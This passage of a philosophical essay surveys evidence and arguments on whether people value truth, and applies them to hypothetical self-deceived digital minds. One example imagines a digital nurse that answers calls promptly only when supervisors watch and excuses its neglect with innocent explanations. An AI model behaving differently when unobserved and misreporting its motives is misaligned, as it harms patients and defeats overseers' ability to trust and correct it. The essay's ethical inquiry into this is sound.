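Philosophical training also doesn't seem to make people much better at the thought experiment. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted part of the story, compared with 39% of the other people who chose it. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that their survey asked "would you enter?" because Nozick did, though they might have asked whether entering is rational. They also left respondents to fill in the details, so a philosopher who would stay out for the sake of her children gives the same answer as one who thinks a life of illusion is worthless.

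### Truths people could use but would rather not have

Someone can refuse the machine without being especially curious. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero studied deliberate ignorance, their term for choosing not to know the answer to a question that matters to you, even when the answer is free. They commissioned face-to-face interviews with representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. The German answers were as follows.

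| Would you want to know… | No |
|---|---|
| from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4% |
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| from what cause you will die? | 87.3% |
| as a newlywed, whether your marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| the result of a football match you are watching on a recording? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
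| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
| whether the sapphire you bought on holiday is genuine? | 48.6% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

The Spanish answers were similar overall. Only 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted to know everything.

Some of these refusals are not evidence against a love of truth. People who don't want to hear the result of a match, or the sex of their baby, will find out soon and are enjoying the suspense. The sapphire can't be returned and testing it costs 50 euros, so people may decline the test just to save money. That case also doesn't meet the researchers' definition, since the answer isn't free. Refusals to learn about death and divorce are stronger evidence, because the answers would be useful. A couple who knew how long they had could decide how much to save and how to spend the time.

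Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero think people decline to know because they want to avoid the choice they might regret most. In one of their examples, a 50-year-old would lose 50 units of satisfaction by learning of an early death, gain 20 by learning of a long life, and gain or lose nothing by learning of an average one. The largest possible change is a loss, so this person declines to know. The rule doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. If the chances were 10% for an early death, 30% for a long life and 60% for an average one, finding out would be worth −5 + 6 + 0 = 1 on average, and someone who went by that average would ask. Declining is consistent with Good's theorem about free information, which counts only what people can do with information, not how it feels to have it.

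People refuse information less often in medicine. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero mention that about 10% of Canadian adults with a family history of Huntington's disease chose not to take a predictive test, and that 20% of at-risk adults in Malawi didn't want their HIV results even when researchers offered them money. People may be more willing to face bad news they can act on, but that can't be the whole explanation, since doctors had no cure for Huntington's. People may also behave differently when making a real decision than when answering a survey.

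The survey also gives little sign that some people generally want the truth and others don't. Germans who didn't want to know when they would die nearly always felt the same about the cause (a correlation of 0.83). But these answers barely predicted whether they wanted to know about an afterlife (0.16) or would have the sapphire tested (0.08).

### Flattering views of oneself

The overconfident contractors are wrong about their own abilities and prospects, so the most relevant studies are about how people should judge their own chances. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) had 127 people read short stories about someone making a financial investment, applying for an academic award, facing surgery or giving a dinner party, and say whether it would be best for that person to be pessimistic, accurate or optimistic. They chose "moderately optimistic" most often, 32.3% of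 the time, and "accurate" only 17.7% of the time. Other participants described themselves and other people as more optimistic than is accurate, but less optimistic than the ideal. Armor and colleagues concluded that people regard optimistically biased predictions as ideal.

People's preference for optimism depends in large part on the word "optimistic". *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?* (Miller and three co-authors, 2021) used three of the same situations. With the original wording, 53% of students' answers favoured optimism. When other students were asked whether the person should underestimate, accurately estimate or overestimate the chance of success, only 20% of their answers favoured overestimating. In a later experiment, 151 of 208 students recommended feeling optimistic about an outcome but making an accurate or low estimate of its likelihood.

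This is close to Pinker's proposal to adjust a mind's motivation and leave its beliefs alone. The students seem to have wanted people to be hopeful without being wrong. But those who answered the question about estimates recommended underestimating about as often as estimating correctly, perhaps to soften possible disappointment.

The people in Miller's stories had little or no control over the outcome, so we can't tell from the results what people think when confidence might help. Armor's participants recommended much more optimism to someone who had made a decision and could still affect the outcome (1.91 on a scale from −4 to 4) than to someone who could do little about a decision that another person had yet to make (0.33). Tenney, Logg and Moore likewise found that people recommended more optimism for someone carrying out a decision than for someone still making one, and expected optimism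 to help when a person's actions could considerably influence the outcome. A contractor bidding for work has that kind of influence, so many people might approve of its confidence, at least while it was doing the work, even if they wouldn't want it to misjudge its record when setting prices.

### The people we love

People seem especially conflicted about the truth when it concerns those closest to them. Nearly nine in ten Germans wouldn't want to know on their wedding day whether the marriage would last. After the fall of East Germany, citizens gained the right to read the files that the Stasi, its secret police, had kept on them. Ralph Hertwig and Dagmar Ellerbrock estimated in 2022 that about 40% of adults believed they had a file, and that more than half of those never looked at it. In interviews, some said they feared learning which friends, relatives or colleagues had informed on them.

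Many people also think that loyalty can justify a belief. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021), Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo described everyday dilemmas in which the evidence conflicted with a moral obligation, such as deciding whether a friend has committed a crime. Participants asked for less evidence when a belief was morally good, and they sometimes recommended a belief that they thought the evidence didn't support.

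Accepting a belief on less evidence needn't involve bias. It can make sense to treat a friend as innocent until the case against them is strong, just as it makes sense to jump away from a stick that might be a snake. But someone who recommends a belief that goes against the evidence is approving of self-deception in a good cause, and a digital mind that sincerely overrated its founder could appeal to the same principle.

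Yet people don't seem content with false love. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version he is right. In the other, they have all deceived him for their own gain. Both lives feel exactly the same to him, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we have the intuition that the first is better. Someone can share this intuition and still leave a Stasi file closed, because they can still hope that the friendship was real and not only want to keep a pleasant belief about it.

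### Three different wants

These studies mix at least three preferences. People may want to know things. They may also want not to be deceived, which is different because someone who leaves a question open has no false belief about it. And they may want real achievements and relationships, whether or not their beliefs about them are accurate. Most Germans in the survey would rather not know whether there is an afterlife, and most people refuse Nozick's machine. These two choices are consistent if people are happy to leave some questions open but don't want a false answer or an imaginary family.

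Small changes to the stories would separate these wants. Suppose the machine let its users remember that nothing in it was real. They wouldn't be deceived, so anyone who still refused would probably want a real poem or a real friend. Or suppose the businessman whose family doesn't love him finds out. If he mainly wanted love, the discovery only makes him miserable, and he may wish he had never made it. If he mainly hated being deceived, he is better off in one respect for knowing. We can't learn which he wanted by comparing him with the man whose family does love him, because that man has both love and the truth.

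The wish for real achievements and relationships may explain many of the refusals to plug in, but it gives people little reason to object to the overconfident contractors. Those minds overestimate their ability, but they build real bridges for real clients and finish 80% of them on time. The wish would matter more if they were also wrong about their relationships with each other. If two minds each sincerely overrated their own loyalty, and neither would help the other in a crisis, they would lack the friendship they thought they had.

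People's wish to know the truth counts against self-deceiving minds only up to a point, because people sometimes prefer not to know. Most say they wouldn't want to know the date of their death, and a contractor that never checked its record, and admitted it didn't know how punctual it was, would be making a similar choice. Self-deception goes further because it replaces an open question with a flattering answer.

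So the wish not to be deceived bears most directly on self-deceived descendants, but the studies provide limited evidence about it. In Kagan's story, other people deceive the man, and people may object partly because his family is using him. That objection also applies to agents whose principal has deliberately misinformed them, but not to a mind that has deceived itself, because nobody else is responsible. The closest evidence on self-deception comes from Miller's students, who seldom recommended overestimating one's chances but were not reluctant to recommend underestimating them.

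People may also want less truth for others than for themselves, which would matter here because minds in the distant future will be strangers to everyone alive today. When Weijers's students chose for a stranger, support for reality fell from about 68% to 56%. They might have been judging more coolly, which the experiment was designed to encourage, or they might have cared less whether a stranger was living an illusion.

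## Whether reflection would keep truth as a value, and how self-deceived descendants would be judged

Most people say they would refuse a blissful illusion, and most would also rather not know when they will die. They gave these answers in a few minutes, and some might change them if they thought for a long time and had all the facts. Someone could decide that truth matters only because it is useful, or could come to care about it more. How harshly we should judge self-deceived descendants depends partly on what people would conclude after such reflection.

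### Three views of what truth is worth

In *True to Life*, Lynch argues that it is good to believe what is true, and that truth can be worth caring about for its own sake as well as for what it gets us. Lynch also thinks that pursuing truth is part of a happy life and matters to our relationships and politics. Many philosophers agree that true beliefs are valuable, and Whiting's *The Good and the True* collects several statements of this view, including one by Paul Horwich. Horwich thinks the value is moral. According to Lee's *Horwich on the Value of Truth* (2020), Horwich holds that we ought to want our beliefs to be true, but that this isn't part of what the word "true" means. Someone could therefore fully understand the word without caring whether their beliefs are true.

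People who value truth for its own sake can still value other things more. Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, eventually rejects the idea that truth is good in itself, but defends it against the bad objection that a dying man may be happier not knowing that these are his last days. This example shows that other things can outweigh truth, which is compatible with truth having some value in itself.

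Others think truth is only a tool, and not always the best one. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) imagines a genie who offers us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He expects most of us to lose interest once we see what true belief is. He treats a belief as a brain state that we match with a possible state of affairs, and the belief is true if that state of affairs is real. Our matching rule links the thought "Thales drank water" to a certain Greek sage and to H₂O. A different rule could link it to H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that resembles water, and the thought would then be TRUE* if Thales drank either. Countless rules are possible, and Stich thinks we inherited ours largely by accident. He sees no intrinsic value in beliefs that are true by our rule, and he thinks some other rules would serve us better.

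A true belief seems to have harmed Harry, the traveller whose plane crashes. He would have lived if he had been wrong about his departure time and right about everything else. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, replies that a good bet can lose. If you win $1,000 when a random card isn't an ace and lose $1,000 when it is, the bet is worth about $846 to you on average, even if you then draw an ace. Harry's true belief was a good bet too, because only someone who already knew about the crash could have known that he would do better with a false belief about this flight.

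Loewer also doubts that anyone could knowingly adopt a policy of believing falsehoods, because you will drop a false belief if you know that the policy gave it to you. To compare such policies, Loewer has to suppose that the believer forgets having chosen one. This forgetting is only a thought experiment for humans, but a digital mind could bring it about by editing its memory.

Stich also argues that if we value true beliefs for their own sake, we leave out mental states that are neither true nor false but might make us much happier or more powerful. Chen (2012), in *Why We Care Whether Our Beliefs Are True*, rejects this argument. The argument seems weak, because someone can value both true beliefs and those other states.

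Hazlett (2013), in *A Luxury of the Understanding*, holds that truth is valuable only in that some people love it. Hazlett's (2015) summary of the book gives the example of Karen, a tennis player who is better off overrating her game because it makes her confident. Hazlett thinks unrealistic optimism is often best for people, since it helps them feel satisfied, stay motivated and cope with bad events. This claim relies on research into positive illusions, whose benefits are disputed.

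One could also give final value to some truths and not others. In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Sætra (2022) describe philosophers who think true beliefs are valuable in themselves only when they concern significant matters. Danaher and Sætra object that nobody can say where significance begins, and that seemingly useless truths sometimes turn out to be useful. The second objection doesn't count against this view, because later usefulness is only instrumental value.

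The best way to draw the line may be to ask what a person already cares about for its own sake, such as her own life, the people she loves and her place in the world. A woman who loves her missing brother wants to know whether he is alive, even if she can do nothing for him. Wanting to be right about him seems to be part of loving him. The line will be only as vague as her caring is.

Hazlett would object that friendship sometimes requires us to think too well of our friends, which would make bias good just where truth was supposed to matter most. Someone can overrate a friend's poems and lose very little. But if she wrongly believes that the friend likes her, she doesn't have the friendship that was supposed to justify the bias.

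### Blades of grass

Wrenn calls a truth pointless if believing it has no value apart from whatever value comes from its being true. For example, the number of blades of grass in Wrenn's back yard is either prime or not, and nobody wants to know which. Pointless truths are a good test of whether truth is always good for its own sake, because if it is, even they should be worth something.

Lynch and another philosopher, Jonathan Kvanvig, reply that we ignore the lawn only because we have limited time and better things to do. They argue that we would want all knowledge if getting it took no time or effort. Wrenn concedes that a being who knew everything would seem better, in one way, than a being who knew everything except the pointless truths.

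But Wrenn then asks what we ought to be willing to give up for pointless truths. Someone who wouldn't forgo a bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* would be undervaluing beauty, but someone who wouldn't endure a ten-minute headache to learn a billion facts about lawns wouldn't be making a mistake. Wrenn concludes that truth is at best the least of all intrinsic goods, and probably isn't one.

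The argument assumes that each new truth adds as much value as the last. If the first pointless truth were worth 1 and each later one half as much as the one before, a billion of them would be worth less than 2 in total, and nobody should accept a headache with a value of −3 to get them. Wrenn sets this possibility aside, arguing that if a belief is good in itself, its value shouldn't depend on how many others someone has. But people's preferences can depend on how much they already have, as when a collector wants her first stamp more than her thousandth. Even so, a value that diminishes this quickly could hardly be what people fear losing if their descendants deceive themselves.

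The lawn example is a much weaker objection to the view that only some truths matter for their own sake. If the woman wouldn't put up with a ten-minute headache to find out about her brother, we would doubt that she loved him. Wrenn could say that she wants only relief from worry. We could test this by offering her a pill that relieves the worry just as well by convincing her that he is safe. If she refuses the pill and takes the headache, she also wants the truth about him.

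People may also care about how they arrive at their beliefs. Wrenn imagines two oracles that answer pointless questions. One is right 60% of the time but gives no reasons, and its answers seem implausible. The other is right 59.9% of the time and gives convincing explanations. Wrenn thinks someone who prefers the second oracle isn't making a mistake. Similarly, we might think less of a self-deceived contractor whose view of its record was accurate by luck than of a contractor that counted honestly and got the number wrong.

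### Why not untruth?

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche asked why we should want truth rather than untruth, uncertainty, or even ignorance. He wanted to know how far a judgement helped life to continue and flourish, and he didn't think its falseness was an objection to it.

People who value truth only as a tool can choose untruth whenever it works better. Whether to keep truth as a value is a harder question for people who want truth without exception. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche argued that this wish can't come from a calculation of usefulness, because untruth is often useful too, so it must come from a moral resolve not to deceive anyone, including oneself. Horwich similarly sees the value of truth as moral, but Nietzsche was suspicious of this resolve and thought people had inherited it from the religious faith that truth is divine.

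Wrenn gives less dramatic explanations of why we might value truth for its own sake even if it weren't good in itself. Curiosity may benefit us. We may have come to like truth because we associate it with success. Or aiming at truth may be part of what believing is, as aiming at checkmate is part of playing chess. These explanations make our love of truth poor evidence that truth is good in itself. Wrenn doesn't conclude that we should love truth less, and that seems right. Few parents stop loving their children when they learn that this love has an evolutionary explanation.

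Hazlett still finds a puzzle here. If truth isn't valuable as such, people who always want it seem to be making a mistake, yet it seems wrong to tell them to stop. One solution is to say that loving truth is like loving the sea, which people can do without showing that the sea deserves it. But then someone who doesn't love truth isn't making a mistake either, and Nietzsche's question has no answer that would persuade them.

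People who care only about certain truths can say a little more in defense of wanting them. A woman who asks herself why she shouldn't prefer a false belief about her brother can answer that she wants her brother, and the false belief would give her only the feeling of having him. Her answer won't persuade anyone who cares only about feelings, but it connects her wish for truth to something else she values.

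### A better-informed judge

A natural way to settle such disagreements is to ask what people would value if they knew more and had reflected well (their idealized values). Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would no longer care about Doggo in the same way. According to full-information theories, what is good for Alfred is what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts.

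In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed applying a similar idea to everyone at once, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, then act on those wishes where they agree.

In these procedures, the judge needs all the facts to know what it is choosing between, but it doesn't have to want anyone else to have them. Giving it the facts before asking whether truth matters is therefore less circular than it looks. A woman who has read her own secret-police file might advise a friend, whose file is just as painful, not to read it. She could also want her later self to forget what was in hers. A digital mind that had learned the date of its death could decide, fully informed, to have the memory erased.

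So requiring the judge to be well informed doesn't by itself imply that a good life must be well informed. The requirement still introduces some bias, though, because acquiring so much knowledge could change what the judge likes. A mind that has studied for a thousand years may have come to enjoy it, and may find ignorance unbearable for that reason alone. Carlsmith imagines an even stranger judge, with a galaxy-sized brain, whose idea of a perfect world he can't understand. He doubts he would have to accept its verdict just because it started out as him.

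Carlsmith also asks what to do about someone who cares very little about truth and who, if left alone, would edit themselves to stop asking questions and keep certain illusions for good. Requiring this person's idealized self to learn everything first would impose a standard they reject, but without that requirement, their illusions would affect what counts as good for them. We could compromise by requiring only the facts that bear on what they already want. For example, if someone wants their children to be safe, that person, or at least whoever judges what is good for them, needs to know whether the children are safe.

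Letting each mind choose its own procedure doesn't avoid the problem either. Carlsmith points out that nearly any procedure can end up approving of itself. A mind brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. Similarly, a self-deceived lineage could judge its way of thinking by its own standards and find it excellent, just as a community of scientists could.

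### When reflection ends in different places

Two careful judges who start from the same values may still disagree after reflecting on them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it would be reflection or brainwashing, and can't settle that from the facts.

Whether a mind still values truth after reflection could depend on where its reflection starts. Suppose two copies of the same mind set out to decide whether comforting illusions are bad. One starts by studying the history of official cover-ups, and the other by caring for dying patients who have false hopes. Even after each learns everything the other knows, the first might still insist on truth and the second on mercy, and no further fact would show which was right.

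Carlsmith thinks we might hope that most ways of reflecting lead to roughly the same values, or accept some vagueness if they don't. For example, hardly any idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. He treats his possible selves as advisers who can warn him of mistakes, but he has to choose how far to listen, and he thinks some of those choices create his values rather than discover them.

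Most reflective people would probably agree that engineers should have accurate beliefs about steel and that nobody needs to know how many blades of grass are in a lawn. They would disagree much more about whether flattering or comforting beliefs need to be true. People who already care about the truth about their own lives and relationships have a good chance of still caring after reflection, because giving up that concern would mean caring less about the people and projects involved. But minds that never had this concern might reflect for just as long and never acquire it.

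### A small error about skill

The contractors believe they finish 95% of their jobs on time, when the true figure is 80%. Suppose they otherwise see the world accurately. If truth is only a tool, the harm is limited to the penalties they fail to plan for and the clients who wait for late bridges. If every truth is valuable for its own sake, they lose a little more, though it's hard to say how much. Although the same false belief exists in a million copies, few people would think that makes it a million times as bad.

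If only some truths matter for their own sake, how much the contractors lose by deceiving themselves depends on what they care about. A mind that lives to build bridges on time is wrong about part of its life's work, but about five in six of the successes it is proud of are real. This seems a mild loss, more like Karen's mistake about her tennis than like life in an experience machine.

The contractors could correct themselves fairly easily, since they would only need to read their records properly. It is harder to find out whether they would want to, because a contractor that accepts the true figure no longer holds the false one. Someone could test this by waking a copy of a contractor, showing it the evidence, and asking whether the original should be told. If the copy accepted the evidence and still said no, it would be knowingly endorsing the original's self-deception.

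Many copies might well say no, for the sake of the contracts. They would have less reason to refuse if someone could edit the original to believe the right number and be just as cheerful and hard-working. If they still refused, it would probably be because the false number helps them persuade clients. The clients would then have a complaint of their own, whatever the contractors thought about the value of truth.

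### Minds that are wrong about their motives

Suppose a digital nurse says that it is kind and works for its patients' sake, and sincerely believes this, but is actually motivated by a wish to look good. It answers nine calls in ten promptly when supervisors are watching and four in ten when they aren't, and it has an innocent explanation for every delay.

Minds like this could even believe that they are careful about the truth. *Self Deception about Truthfulness* describes people who are genuinely committed to truthfulness but form beliefs in ways that violate it without noticing. The paper warns that we can find such people on our own side of an argument as well as on the other.

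Even if truth matters only as a tool, this mistake does more harm than the contractors' overconfidence. The nurse can't reliably predict what it will do in an emergency, so others can trust its promises less than it thinks. A friend whom the nurse claimed to love would have a further complaint if it would abandon her as soon as nobody was looking. Anyone who values truths about relationships for their own sake would call this a serious loss, even if the emergency never comes.

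The nurse's mistake also interferes with reflection. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. A mind has to know roughly what its motives are before it can decide which to keep. *The Ethics of False Belief* (Lane, 2010) attributes to the philosopher Allen Wood the view that holding beliefs without sufficient evidence lowers our self-respect and corrupts us, individually and collectively. That seems too strong for a contractor's optimism, but it fits a mind that uses flattering explanations to excuse neglecting its patients.

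The nurse will struggle to correct itself alone, because it would rely on the same biased account of its motives. Outsiders could correct that account by comparing how the nurse behaves on watched and unwatched shifts. If they told the nurse what they found, its response might depend on which part of it they asked. The spokesman might be horrified and want to become as kind as it had claimed to be, while the parts that choose which calls to answer might prefer things as they are. People often side with the wish to be better. Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should automatically win, since it is only another desire. The patients have a simpler reason to side with the spokesman, since they want their calls answered.

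### A civilization with a false story

Suppose a civilization of digital minds believes that a wise founder rescued its ancestors from a dying world and told them to fill the galaxy with monuments before the founder returns. This belief makes them generous to each other and willing to work for distant goals. But the founder was actually a payroll program that happened to copy itself faster than its rivals, and it will not return.

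The story may be an excellent tool, since it prevents wars and doesn't cause bridges to collapse. But the minds are also spending a galaxy's worth of resources on monuments for nobody. Whether that is a waste depends on whether they would enjoy building monuments even without the story.

If truth has final value, this error is worse than the others because it is hard to contain. The minds have to protect their false history from old records, astronomy and questions about where the payroll program came from. If people's place in the world is among the truths that matter most, these minds are also wrong about one of the most important facts in their lives. For example, a mind that spent ten thousand years carving a monument for the founder didn't accomplish what it thought it did.

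Such a civilization would also find its mistake harder to correct than the contractors or the nurse would. Its members have no equivalent of the contractors' century of late jobs to check the story against, and there may be no outsiders. Those who interpret the story may lose power if it is found to be false. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, describes a nearer-term version of this problem, which it calls trust lock-in. If people rely on an untrustworthy source to decide what is true, and that source keeps recommending itself, better sources may never replace it. Forethought suggests building tools that outsiders can audit. For the civilization, that would mean keeping records its authorities couldn't alter.

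In *On Truth in Politics*, a review of Lynch's book of the same name, Capps (2025) reports Lynch's view that truth and democracy are so closely linked that an attack on one is often an attack on the other. That makes it important to know how the workers' story began. If rulers invented it to keep the workers obedient, the rulers have exploited them. If it arose by accident, nobody has wronged the workers, but they may still be unable to hold anyone to account for how the galaxy's resources are used.

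If the minds learned that their story was false, they might keep its customs anyway, as people enjoy a holiday whose legend they know is false. In that case, the civilization didn't need the false belief. If the customs would collapse once everyone knew, that suggests the minds cared whether the story was true and had lost something by their own standards. Some of them might still vote to forget what they had learned, because they valued peace more than knowing the truth. Their choice would deserve some respect, but they would also be deciding for the minds who wanted to remember and for every mind born later.

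### How technology changes the judges

Our descendants may also come to value truth differently without reflecting on it. Danaher and Sætra study how technology changes what people regard as good or right, whether or not those views are correct. They open with a disputed theory that stirrups made mounted knights much more effective in battle, that societies therefore reorganised themselves to support knights, and that new ideas about honour and rank followed.

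Danaher and Sætra think digital technology is making truth less useful to many people. Falsehoods are harder to identify, and people can more easily avoid unwelcome facts or spend time in virtual worlds that suit them better. But as truth becomes scarcer, some people may value it more for its own sake. Danaher and Sætra mention online communities that try hard to avoid biased reasoning, and they expect experts who can detect fakes to gain influence. People who care about truth would then have to trust those experts.

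Trust could change in a similar way. Danaher and Sætra suggest that if people have lie detectors, or think they do, they will need to trust each other less. Choosing to trust someone anyway would then be a stronger sign of respect. Among readable minds, a friend who could inspect your thoughts but chose not to would show you a kind of respect that humans can hardly show each other, and would give up some truth for the sake of the friendship.

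Much of this is speculation, as Danaher and Sætra say, and scarcity could also have the opposite effect, since people may stop wanting what they can no longer get. If future minds turn out not to care about truth, that won't show that they thought about it more carefully than we have, because they may just have grown up with better illusions. Our own concern for truth is open to the same doubt, since we grew up in a world where false beliefs about food and weather could kill.

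### Binding the descendants

If people today could shape the minds that come after them, they would have to decide whether to make those minds care about truth. In his paper on enhancing our truth orientation, Hanson warns that they could get this wrong by overestimating their ability to know what is best. According to Peter (2005), in *Truth and Human Nature*, a blog post about the paper, Hanson calls this "moral arrogance" and attributes part of the conflict between generations to at least one side having it.

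We have good reason to take this charge seriously. Danaher and Sætra point out that some of our ancestors thought slavery was good, and we may hold beliefs that are just as mistaken. An ancestor who could have fixed the values of everyone born since would have done great harm. Our confidence that a self-deceived life is a poor one may look just as bad to minds that have lived both with and without self-deception.

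But we can be arrogant in this sense only if there is something to be wrong about. If Hazlett is right that truth's value consists entirely in love of it, then present people who love truth and descendants who don't love it want different things, but they don't disagree about any fact. We could still be arrogant about our own idealized values by assuming we know where reflection would lead us. Peter makes the related point that some conflict would remain even if both sides judged the harms and benefits perfectly, because each generation cares about different beings. Two groups alive at the same time could settle the matter with a payment, but we can't bargain with minds that don't exist yet, especially when our choice helps decide which of them will exist.

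Hanson has similarly accused people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values that will steer the future. In a later essay, Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it identifies a real reason for discomfort. The discomfort seems right, but leaving the matter to competition would also shape our descendants. Their beliefs would then depend on what gets copied, and we have no more reason to trust that process than our own judgment about what is good for them.

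One option gentler than making every mind love truth is for people today to leave complete, well-protected records and try to ensure that any mind that wants to read them can. A civilization that preferred its founding story could leave them unread. This isn't neutral, because archives use resources and some minds would rather live where nobody could ever read such records. Still, preserving records is easier to undo than losing them. Our descendants can destroy records they don't need, whereas if the last copy disappears, they may have no way to learn where they came from.
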